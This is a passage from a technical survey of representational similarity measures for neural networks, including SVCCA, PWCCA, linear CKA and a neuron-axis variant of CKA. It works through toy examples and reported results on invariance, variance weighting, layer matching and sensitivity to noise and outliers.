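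Dropping the low-variance directions also weakens CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations. SVCCA is still invariant to rotation, because rotating a layer changes neither its singular values nor its response patterns along the leading directions. But stretching a layer can change which directions are kept. For example, the layers [a, b] and [a, c] score 0.5. Stretching a tenfold in both layers raises the score to 1, while stretching b and c instead lowers it to 0. Kornblith and colleagues describe SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear transformations only if the retained subspace stays the same.

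Raghu and colleagues had another reason for applying the singular value decomposition first. Suppose layer A has 50 directions, and layers B and C each contain those 50 plus 150 more, which are noise in B but useful in C. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. The decomposition distinguishes the two cases by reducing B to about 50 directions and leaving C with 200. But the final score is still 1 in both cases, because it is an average over the smaller layer's directions. A wide layer can therefore score as identical to any layer whose directions it contains, which is the same flaw that Khosla and Williams found in semi-matching.

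### PWCCA: weight each correlation

Morcos and colleagues keep all the directions and change the average. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the canonical variables that account for more of the layer's activity. If xⱼ is the j-th neuron of the first layer, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

In the noise pair, h₁ = a and h₂ = b. The weights are 10 and 1, so the score is (10 × 1 + 1 × 0)/11 ≈ 0.91. The score uses no threshold, and a small change in a weak direction changes it only slightly.

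| Comparison | Mean CCA | SVCCA at 99% of variance | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted with base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated with base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched with base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise pair: [10a, b] with [10a, c] | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Shared neuron weak: [10b, a] with [10c, a] | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |

CCA cannot distinguish the cases in the last two rows, but both variants separate them clearly. Neither variant solves the problem of wide layers. For the three-neuron layers above, every canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA's weighted average is also 1, whatever the weights. SVCCA removes no directions because none is weak enough to fall below its cut-off.

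Morcos and colleagues tested the variants on simulated layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Some of the neurons carried a signal that both layers shared, up to a rotation, and the rest carried separate, weaker noise. As the share of signal neurons fell, the plain mean dropped sharply, PWCCA stayed fairly stable, and SVCCA was in between. The 99% rule probably explains SVCCA's result. If there are 20 signal neurons and 180 noise neurons with a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, noise still makes up about 8% of the variance, so SVCCA must keep most of the noise directions to reach 99%.

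#### What the weights depend on

PWCCA takes its weights from one of the two layers, so it is not symmetric. For example, if a, b and c are uncorrelated signals with equal variance, comparing a layer with neurons [10a, b] to one with neurons [a, c] gives 0.91 with the first layer's weights and 0.5 with the second's. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) reports that the original code uses the weights of the layer with fewer dimensions. Others compute both scores and average them.

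The weights also depend on the neuron axes. A direction of length 1 that lies entirely in one neuron has weight 1. If it is instead spread evenly over four neurons, its product with each is 1/2, and its weight is 2. Rotating the layer that supplies the weights can therefore change the PWCCA score, whereas plain CCA and SVCCA are invariant to rotation. For [10a, b] against [(a+b)/√2, c], PWCCA is 0.5, and rotating the first layer by 30 degrees lowers it to 0.487. Changes to the other layer have no effect as long as its span stays the same.

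Squaring the products in the weights would remove this dependence, since a rotation preserves sums of squares. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the canonical correlations as well turns PWCCA into ordinary linear regression, so the result is the share of the first layer's variance that the second layer explains. For the noise pair, this share is 100/101, or about 0.99.

Like SVCCA, PWCCA has more than one formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* defines the weight as the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs, and attributes this to the reference code. If the canonical variables have length 1, that sum does not involve the neurons. In the noise pair, the sum is 2 for both a and b, so the score would be 0.5, the same as plain CCA.

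### A few directions carry the task

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to test how many of a layer's directions a network needs to stay accurate. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and ranked the directions in a layer by how well they matched the other network. Then they projected the layer's output onto the leading directions and passed the result to the rest of the network, without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Reaching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, required far more than 25 neurons.

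When Raghu and colleagues restricted the network to the 100 neurons most important to these top 20 directions, it was less accurate than with the 20 directions themselves, so each direction involves five or more neurons on average. This fits the poor one-to-one matches that Li and colleagues had found in deeper layers, since two networks can share a direction that neither represents with a single neuron.

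The result is less surprising for a layer near the output of a ten-class classifier, which has only ten scores to produce. Kornblith and colleagues later estimated that two such networks share about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer. The baselines also do not show whether the comparison with a second network matters, because the leading principal components of the first network alone might have done equally well.

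A layer that uses few directions can also be compressed. Projecting its activations onto k directions and folding the projection into the next layer's weights reduces the computation for a layer of p neurons to about k/p of the original. Raghu and colleagues shrank five consecutive layers at the top of a network to 35% of their size with almost no loss of accuracy. Directions that matched the network's own output scores worked better than directions that matched a second network.

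### Layers settle from the bottom up

The best-known result from SVCCA is that layers near the input reached their final representations before later layers did. Raghu and colleagues found this by comparing every layer at many points in training with its final state. The pattern held in a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, except in the very last layers, and a recurrent language model behaved similarly.

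This suggested a training method called freeze training, which uses less computation because frozen layers no longer need gradients. In a ten-layer network, for example, the first layer stops updating after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on new images improved slightly in both networks.

Morcos and colleagues confirmed the pattern in recurrent networks trained on two text collections. In a deeper network, the results changed noticeably when they replaced PWCCA with the plain mean.

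Some of this order comes from the layered structure itself. Each layer computes its output from the layers below it, so a change in an early layer usually affects every later one. Optimization may also contribute. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) cites work from 2023 that found that early layers converge faster and attributed this to a smoother optimization landscape.

Later studies of language models mostly support the finding for the first layers. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a 2024 replication that used CKA on Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. ITDA's own measure gave a more limited result in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Only the first two layers settled before training ended, and at the second-to-last checkpoint, deeper layers were further from their final state. *Layer by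 Layer* (2025) also found that Pythia's earliest layers barely change after the initial phase, and that the middle layers change most.

By contrast, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that the number of dimensions each layer effectively uses collapsed early in training, most of all in the deepest layers, in all 32 combinations of task and model size. In one case it was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. After the models had learned the task, the number recovered in the middle layers but stayed low in the last.

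This counts against a broader reading of Raghu and colleagues' result, in which networks finish learning simple features before building complex ones on them. It does not directly contradict the result itself, because a layer can compress early and still keep changing which dimensions it uses.

### Generalizing and memorizing networks

Networks can fit a training set even when its labels are random, but only by memorizing it. Morcos and colleagues asked whether such networks differ from each other more than networks that learn real labels. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five on the same images with one shared set of random labels. Both groups reached almost zero training loss.

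In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar by PWCCA, probably because any image classifier needs features such as edge detectors. In later layers, the generalizing networks were clearly more similar to each other than the memorizing ones were. Although the memorizing networks had all learned the same labels, they were no more similar to each other than to the generalizing networks.

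When Morcos and colleagues compared the networks' final outputs, the memorizing networks necessarily agreed with one another on training images, but only the generalizing networks agreed on test images.

Plain CCA and SVCCA showed the same broad difference between the groups, but plain CCA did not show that generalizing networks become more alike again in the last two layers. Cosine and Euclidean distance between raw activations did not show the difference.

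Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the same contrast in predictions, with 20 networks per condition. Networks that had memorized the same random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images. As training continued, their predictions on new images became more confident but disagreed more. The same happened when random pixels replaced the images, so the disagreement does not depend on the structure of natural pictures. Attri and Guth compared only outputs, so their result supports what Morcos and colleagues claimed about how memorizing networks respond to new inputs, but does not test the claim about hidden layers.

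### Width, similarity and test accuracy

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard number of filters to seven times that number. The average distance (1 minus PWCCA) between networks of the same width fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest to 0.28 for the widest.

A similarity index can change with layer size for purely statistical reasons. Every comparison therefore used random subsets of 128 filters to keep the size constant. A second check repeated the measurement before training, where the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect comes from training.

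Kornblith and colleagues observed this finding again with CKA, and Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks trained on synthetic data had more similar representations. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, found that the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed with width. The studies used different networks, but together their results suggest that widening a layer makes its subspace more reproducible, but not its individual neurons.

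Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between the distance separating two networks and their test accuracy. They computed the distances on training data and suggested that similarity between runs might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set.

But the networks in this comparison differed in width, and wider networks were both more accurate and more similar, so width alone could produce most of the correlation. The figure does not show that more similar pairs are more accurate among networks of the same width.

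Another of their experiments shows that learning rate can also affect the distance. They trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates. Grouping the networks by distance produced five clusters that corresponded to learning rate, even though many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy. The same clusters appeared in an unrelated test of how robust each network was to the removal of filters.

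Nielsen and colleagues found equally good CIFAR-10 classifiers whose two-dimensional final representations were dissimilar. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in the other.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave the two networks in each pair different training histories, then the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks soon matched in accuracy. The networks in a pair still disagreed on about 3% of inputs, and their hidden layers differed according to their training history.

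*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) later also estimated test error by comparing two runs, but used their predictions on test images instead of their hidden layers on training images. It showed that the rate at which two runs disagree on unlabelled test images is a good estimate of their test error.

They explain the match by calibration, meaning that the average confidence of many runs equals their accuracy. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, reply that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

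### Where researchers still use these indexes

CKA has largely replaced CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA for comparing layers between separately trained networks since 2019, when Kornblith and colleagues showed that the three older measures often fail to match a layer in one convolutional network to the corresponding layer in another. The CCA family is still commonly used to measure how much a layer has in common with a set of known properties.

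Pasad applied several indexes to speech models, comparing each layer with the identity of the sounds and words in a recording and with word meanings. Mean CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA varied across layers in nearly the same way. The highest canonical correlation alone was uninformative for sounds and words because it was high in every layer. PWCCA scores tracked how well a layer worked for tasks such as speech recognition, including across different models. CKA did so less reliably, and its scores never exceeded 0.4. Pasad therefore recommends PWCCA.

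This recommendation is compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' criticism. The known properties in Pasad's study had between 39 and 500 dimensions, most of them meaningful by construction, so one side of the comparison had few noise directions to dilute the average.

Speech researchers have continued to use PWCCA to interpret models. *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) applies it to a model that assesses the speech of patients with oral and throat cancer. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) compares the layers of the speech model WavLM with 17 acoustic features. It first reduces each layer from 1,536 dimensions to 50 principal components, because CCA needs more samples than dimensions, and averages the PWCCA scores from both directions.

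Keeping a fixed number of components has become a common substitute for the 99% rule. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) keeps only three when it compares a model with brain recordings. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) keeps 64 or 128 and finds consistently high correlations between independently trained text-embedding models. A fixed number makes the sample size easier to control, but the score describes only the strongest directions, so two models could agree on their top 64 components and differ in the rest.

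Other recent studies adapt SVCCA. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies it to the weights of sparse autoencoders from different language models, to see whether their features span similar subspaces. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), which relates connectivity inside language models to their reasoning performance, replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations. The Fisher transform, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), stretches the scale near 1, turning 0.5 into 0.55 and 0.99 into 2.65. A few directions with correlations near 1 can then dominate the sum, which has no upper limit and grows with the number of directions kept.

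## Linear CKA

Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) measures how similar two layers are by comparing which inputs each layer represents as similar. Like the CCA family, it doesn't require pairing neurons, but it gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019.

### Two ways to compute the same number

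Multiplying a centered layer X by its own transpose gives the n × n table XXᵀ. The entry in row i and column k is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and k, so it is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. The rows and columns of the second layer's table, YYᵀ, stand for the same inputs, so the two tables are the same size even if the layers have different widths. One can therefore multiply the tables entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

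The second method takes the dot product of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y, squares each result and adds up the squares. On centered data, each dot product is n − 1 times the covariance of the two neurons.

These two sums are always equal. If Xᵢⱼ is the output of neuron j on input i, then

Σᵢₖ (XXᵀ)ᵢₖ (YYᵀ)ᵢₖ
= Σᵢₖ (Σⱼ XᵢⱼXₖⱼ)(Σₗ YᵢₗYₖₗ)
= Σⱼₗ (Σᵢ XᵢⱼYᵢₗ)(Σₖ XₖⱼYₖₗ)
= Σⱼₗ ⟨xⱼ, yₗ⟩² = ‖XᵀY‖².

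The middle step only changes the order of summation. Both resulting brackets equal the dot product of neuron j in X with neuron l in Y, so their product is a square.

Both methods give the same sum for the toy layers [a, b] and [a, c]. In the table for [a, b], every diagonal entry is 1/2. Inputs 1 and 4 lie at opposite corners of the square, as do inputs 2 and 3, and the entries for these pairs are −1/2. All other entries are 0. The table for [a, c] has the same pattern, but the opposite corners are inputs 1 and 3, and inputs 2 and 4. Only the four diagonal entries are nonzero in both tables, so the sum of products is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Comparing neurons instead gives four dot products, of which only ⟨a, a⟩ = 1 is nonzero, so the sum of squares is also 1.

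The identity also saves memory. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons in each layer, a matrix of similarities between every pair of inputs has 100 million entries, but XᵀY has only 262,144.

### Centering and normalization

The sum grows when either layer's activations get larger. Dividing by the corresponding quantity for each layer with itself removes this effect:

linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

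For [a, b] and [a, c], the denominator is √2 × √2 = 2, so linear CKA is 0.5.

As *SOTAlign* (2026) notes, linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables when each is read as one long list of n² numbers. It lies between 0 and 1, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and the numerator here is a sum of squares. It equals 1 only if one table is a multiple of the other, meaning that a rotation and an overall rescaling turn one layer into the other (after adding neurons with constant output if the widths differ). If each layer has a single neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons, so a neuron and its negative score 1, whereas correlation matching scores them −1.

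Without the normalization, linear CKA is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) with linear kernels, up to a constant factor. Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

The centered and normalized form comes from Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and they wanted to choose kernels whose similarities match those between the labels. An earlier version of alignment did not center the tables, so it could give a low score to a kernel that separates two classes perfectly. For example, suppose a share α of the points lies at (−1, 0) with label −1, the rest lies at (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. The uncentered alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), or 0.71 for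 classes of equal size, while the centered alignment is 1 whatever the class sizes.

The difference also appeared when Cortes and colleagues correlated the alignment of various kernels with their accuracy on five real data sets. On one of them, the correlation was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without it.

In neural networks, uncentered tables usually exaggerate similarity, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have positive means. For example, adding 1 to every output of the uncorrelated neurons a and b raises their uncentered alignment from 0 to 16/25 = 0.64, but leaves the centered score at 0.

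Linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976. It also equals Tucker's congruence coefficient, from 1951, applied to the tables of dot products. A nonlinear version, RBF CKA, replaces each dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs' activations. A smaller σ puts more emphasis on close neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that linear CKA, too, is completely determined by the squared distances between the inputs' representations, and that multiplying all of these by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Rotations preserve the distances, which is another way to see why they have no effect on linear CKA.

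### Weighting directions by their variance

The relation to CCA becomes clear when one writes both indexes in terms of principal components. Let u₁, u₂, … be the response patterns along the principal directions of X, scaled to length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be their squared singular values, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

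mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁

linear regression = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / Σᵢ λᵢ

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

CCA, linear regression (the share of variance in X that a regression on Y explains) and linear CKA all add up the same squared overlaps between directions, but they weight them differently. CCA counts every overlap equally, regression weights each one by the variance in X, and CKA weights each one by the variance in both layers. SVCCA and PWCCA also try to reduce the influence of weak directions, but linear CKA treats the two layers symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition.

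Whitening both layers sets every λ and μ to 1. For layers of equal width, linear CKA of the whitened layers then equals the mean squared CCA correlation. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a regularized form of CCA, suitably normalized, gives CCA when there is no penalty on large weights, regression when the penalty is infinitely strong on one side, and linear CKA when it is infinitely strong on both. They advise against the intermediate versions because choosing the penalties by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on sample size.

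| Comparison | Mean squared CCA | Linear regression | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted with base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated with base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched with base | 1 | 1 | 0.714 |
| Noise pair: [10a, b] with [10a, c] | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Shared neuron weak: [10b, a] with [10c, a] | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

For the stretched layer, the numerator is 10² + 1² = 101 and the denominator is √2 × √10,001 ≈ 141.4. Stretching *a* further would lower the score only slightly, towards 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. At that limit, all the variance in the stretched layer lies along one direction, while the variance in the base layer is still split equally between two.

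The noise pair scores 10,000/10,001, even though half the neurons in each layer are unrelated to any neuron in the other. These weak neurons account for about 1% of the variance, but because CKA multiplies the variances of both layers, their influence shrinks to about 0.01%. This reduction is desirable if b and c are noise, as the example assumes, but it makes the score badly misleading if the network relies on them.

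Networks can rely on directions with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one a linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in its last hidden layer the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. If each feature had its own direction, this ratio of about ten to one would become a hundred to one in linear CKA.

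Lampinen and colleagues then compared networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that also compares tables of similarities between inputs. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks also resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks. Lampinen and colleagues did not test CKA, but its weighting by variance makes it vulnerable to the same error.

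### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the indexes with what they call a sanity check. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, left out the output layer, and counted how often the corresponding layer scored highest on each index.

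| Index | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalization) | 22.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, depending on σ | 80.6 to 99.3 |

Random guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time, and most of the CCA family did no better. Changing SVCCA's cut-off did not help. Mean CCA did much worse than chance, which suggests a systematic error. Most of the matches were probably to the widest layers, because a layer with very many neurons can reproduce part of almost any response pattern. Linear CKA differs from HSIC only in its normalization, so comparing their results shows how much the normalization contributes.

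The gap largely disappeared in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, which process the source sentence. They used activations for 75,804 tokens, taken from four points within each sublayer. Every index did much better than guessing, which would be right about 8% of the time.

| Index | After normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding to the residual stream |
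|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. These models' layers all have the same width, and there were far more tokens than neurons, so neither condition that probably hurt CCA in the convolutional networks was present. CCA's failure in those networks is therefore better evidence against using it on very wide layers than against ignoring stretching in general.

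However, ignoring stretching caused CCA to miss a pattern that was consistent across networks. After the scaling step, linear CKA showed that attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones. That step multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor, which leaves CCA unchanged.

#### Is this the right test?

The check assumes that layers at the same depth perform the same function in networks with the same architecture. This is plausible, but it is one of the things a similarity index is meant to test. If one network detected a feature in its fourth layer and another detected it in its fifth, an index that correctly matched those two layers would score worse on the check.

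An index can also pass the test without measuring anything the networks have learned. If every layer had a different width, an index that only compared widths would score 100%. Linear CKA does not compare widths directly, but it is sensitive to how variance is spread over directions, and the architecture may give each depth a characteristic spread. The test depends only on how the index ranks layers, so it provides no evidence about whether a CKA of 0.8 means that two layers are alike in any useful sense. A failure is more informative than a pass, provided that the layers at different depths differ.

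Kornblith and colleagues had stronger evidence from an experiment whose result they checked without CKA. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network to make it up to eight times as deep. The deepest version was less accurate than the original (91.3% against 93.9%), and more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, as measured by linear CKA. If these layers added little, a simple classifier trained on their activations should not improve with depth, and its accuracy did stop rising less than halfway through the network.

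They also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar across the two data sets but much less similar to those of untrained networks, so the architecture alone does not explain the similarity.

### The argument over rotation

Kornblith and colleagues want a similarity index to ignore rotations but not stretching. Besides their argument from gradient descent, they cite the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales each neuron during training, as evidence that scale affects learning. They also argue that distances between activations, which rotations preserve but stretching changes, are meaningful. For example, some methods for generating images measure how similar two pictures look by the distance between their activations in a trained network.

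*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly argues that requiring individual neurons to match makes two populations that arrange the inputs in the same way look more different than they are.

Khosla and Williams reply that many different sets of single-neuron responses can produce the same arrangement of inputs, so a rotation-invariant index cannot show whether the neurons themselves are alike. In their gradual-rotation test, linear CKA would have stayed the same while the soft matching score fell.

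A rotation before a ReLU also affects the network's computation, since later layers cannot undo it. The argument from gradient descent is also weaker for models trained with Adam, because Adam's updates depend on the neuron axes. Klabunde and colleagues mention an even clearer case, word representations built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". It makes no sense to treat rotated versions of these representations as equivalent.

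Whether a similarity index should ignore rotations depends on the layer and the question. The residual streams of separately trained transformers appear to differ by roughly a random rotation, so an index sensitive to rotations would miss nearly everything they share. In a ReLU layer, a high CKA score shows that two networks arrange the inputs similarly, but they may do so with different neurons. Transferring an explanation of individual neurons from one network to another therefore requires a different measure.

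### A version of CKA that respects neuron axes

Godfrey and colleagues designed such a measure, G-ReLU-CKA, by changing the kernel. It ignores only the symmetries of the ReLU, namely reordering and positive rescaling of neurons. To compute it, one centers each neuron's responses and scales them to length 1. The similarity of two inputs is then the largest product of their activations on any single neuron, where linear CKA would use the sum of these products over all neurons:

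linear CKA: Kᵢₖ = Σⱼ XᵢⱼXₖⱼ

G-ReLU-CKA: Kᵢₖ = maxⱼ XᵢⱼXₖⱼ.

A rotation preserves the sum but generally changes the maximum. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that Godfrey and colleagues use an estimator that corrects for small samples. With the ordinary formula, which is easier to check by hand, the rotated toy layer scores 1/3 against the base and the stretched layer scores 1. Linear CKA gives the rotated layer 1 and the stretched layer 0.714.

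The noise pair scores −1/3, although Godfrey and colleagues say the measure lies between 0 and 1. The score can be negative because the maximum is not a true kernel, meaning that its values are not always the dot products of some set of vectors. Godfrey and colleagues originally claimed that the maximum was a kernel, but corrected the claim after Derek Lim found a counterexample. They also suggest replacing it with exp(−c Σⱼ|Xᵢⱼ − Xₖⱼ|), where c is a positive constant, which is a true kernel and still depends on the neuron axes.

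They compared G-ReLU-CKA with ordinary CKA on pairs of small convolutional networks and pairs of ResNet20s, all trained on CIFAR-10. Under both measures, layers at the same depth were the most similar, early layers were highly similar, and the ResNets' block structure was visible in the scores. The main difference was that later layers were less similar between runs under G-ReLU-CKA. This fits their stitching results, where reordering and rescaling worked less well beyond the first layers.

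Godfrey and colleagues made another comparison using a similarity score based on the Procrustes distance, once allowing rotations and once allowing only reordering and rescaling. In the convolutional networks, the scores were 0.77 and 0.62 at layer 3, and 0.51 and 0.44 at layer 10. Agreement between populations and agreement between neurons both fell with depth, and the gap between them narrowed. This comparison therefore doesn't support the otherwise natural conclusion that later layers agree as populations but increasingly disagree neuron by neuron. Godfrey and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran only sanity tests on their measures.

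### Linear CKA on large models

Researchers now often use linear CKA to measure how a language model's layers change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares a model's activations for the same user query under different system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation). It averages the scores over 100 queries. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). In all four models, the later layers changed most.

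Both studies compare activations within one model or between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, so the neurons already correspond one to one. Rotation invariance is therefore unnecessary, and it can hide a change. The fine-tuning study interprets a score of 1 as an unchanged layer, but a layer whose activations had rotated would also score 1. *The System Prompt Illusion* partly addresses this problem by also reporting cosine similarity, which compares the activations directly, and the effects of swapping activations between conditions.

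Comparisons between different models need an index that ignores the order and number of neurons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) applies linear CKA to all 91 pairs of 14 language models and argues that models can have similar representations but reason differently.

The largest dispute concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even across text and images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested it on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and their captions. For each pair, it took the highest linear CKA between a layer of one model and a layer of the other. The correlation between this score and the language model's capability was 0.86, but it fell to 0.45 after a correction for the similarity expected by chance. For a measure based on shared nearest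 neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Shi and colleagues reply that applying the correction to the highest score over all layers can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of each model, the trend kept its sign after correction. They conclude that it is still an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry.

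They also show that two models can have a CKA close to zero even when the distances between inputs have the same order in both, so that every input has the same nearest neighbours. This can happen when one model's distances are a sufficiently distorted version of the other's and the inputs vary along few directions.

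## How noise, outliers and small samples distort the scores

A population-level index can be robust to weak noise in a layer, to a few inputs that produce extreme activations, to a few neurons with extreme outputs, or to a small number of inputs, but none of the indexes is robust to all four. Researchers still often treat them as robust in general. For example, *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for machine unlearning, defends linear CKA as a stable way to compare networks from different training runs.

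### Weak noise and strong noise

Linear CKA is least affected by weak noise. It gives the noise pair a score of 0.9999, compared with 0.5 for mean CCA. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a layer's strongest directions are much larger than its weakest.

CKA loses this advantage when the noise is strong, because it weights directions by their variance whether or not they matter. For example, the layer [a, b, 20c], where c is noise, contains everything in the layer [a, b]. CCA between the two is therefore 1, and a linear regression recovers [a, b] perfectly from [a, b, 20c]. But linear CKA is only 0.004, and SVCCA is 0 because c explains 99.5% of the variance in [a, b, 20c] and is the only direction that SVCCA keeps from that layer.

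Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted networks to solve a task in a new way, so they penalized similarity to a network that had already learned it. Penalizing CKA would not have ensured a new solution, because a network could lower its CKA by keeping the old solution and adding large, irrelevant activity. They calculate that if the old solution occupies k dimensions and there are n inputs, such noise can reduce CKA to the order of √(k/n), which is about 0.03 for k = 10 and n = 10,000. The calculation assumes that noise neurons far outnumber inputs, but with fewer noise neurons CKA falls even lower.

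Qian and Pehlevan instead penalized how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the old network's. Added noise leaves this score at 1, so it does not reduce the penalty. They note that using CCA would also have solved the problem.

### A single outlying input

Suppose two layers both place the first input a distance c away from all the others. Let e be the vector (1, 0, 0, …, 0) after centering. When c is large, X is approximately c·evᵀ, where v is the direction in which the input moved. Its table of similarities XXᵀ is then approximately c²eeᵀ, which doesn't depend on v. The same holds for Y, so the two tables become proportional and CKA tends to 1, however the layers represent the other n − 1 inputs.

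If only X has the outlier, then

CKA → eᵀYYᵀe / (‖e‖² ‖YYᵀ‖).

The numerator is the squared length of the first input's activations in Y, and ‖e‖² is almost 1. Suppose Y spreads its variance evenly over d directions, so that YYᵀ has d equal eigenvalues λ. Then ‖YYᵀ‖ = λ√d, and the squared length for a typical input is dλ/n. CKA therefore tends to

(dλ/n) / (λ√d) = √d/n.

With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001, even if the two layers are identical on every other input.

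Finite outliers also distort CKA. In this example, an input with activations about 32 times the typical length lowers the CKA of two otherwise identical layers to about 0.67, and one with 100 times the typical length lowers it to 0.10. If two unrelated layers share the outlier, the same lengths raise their CKA to about 0.5 and 0.97, respectively.

Neuron matching by Pearson correlation has a similar fault. Two neurons that both respond to one input with a huge positive output have a correlation near 1, regardless of their other responses. If only one of them responds this way, their correlation falls to around 1/√n in size for n inputs. An input that strongly drives every neuron in both networks gives all pairings a correlation near 1, so the matching is arbitrary. Unlike CKA, however, matching limits the distortion when an input affects few neurons, because it gives each neuron equal weight.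 In a layer of 500 neurons, a single distorted neuron can change the average matched correlation by at most 2/500.

The outlier barely changes the CCA score. It shifts the responses along a single direction v, so any weighted sum of neurons whose weights are perpendicular to v stays the same. For two otherwise identical layers of p neurons, at least p − 1 canonical correlations therefore stay at exactly 1. If two unrelated layers share an outlier, it raises only one canonical correlation to 1.

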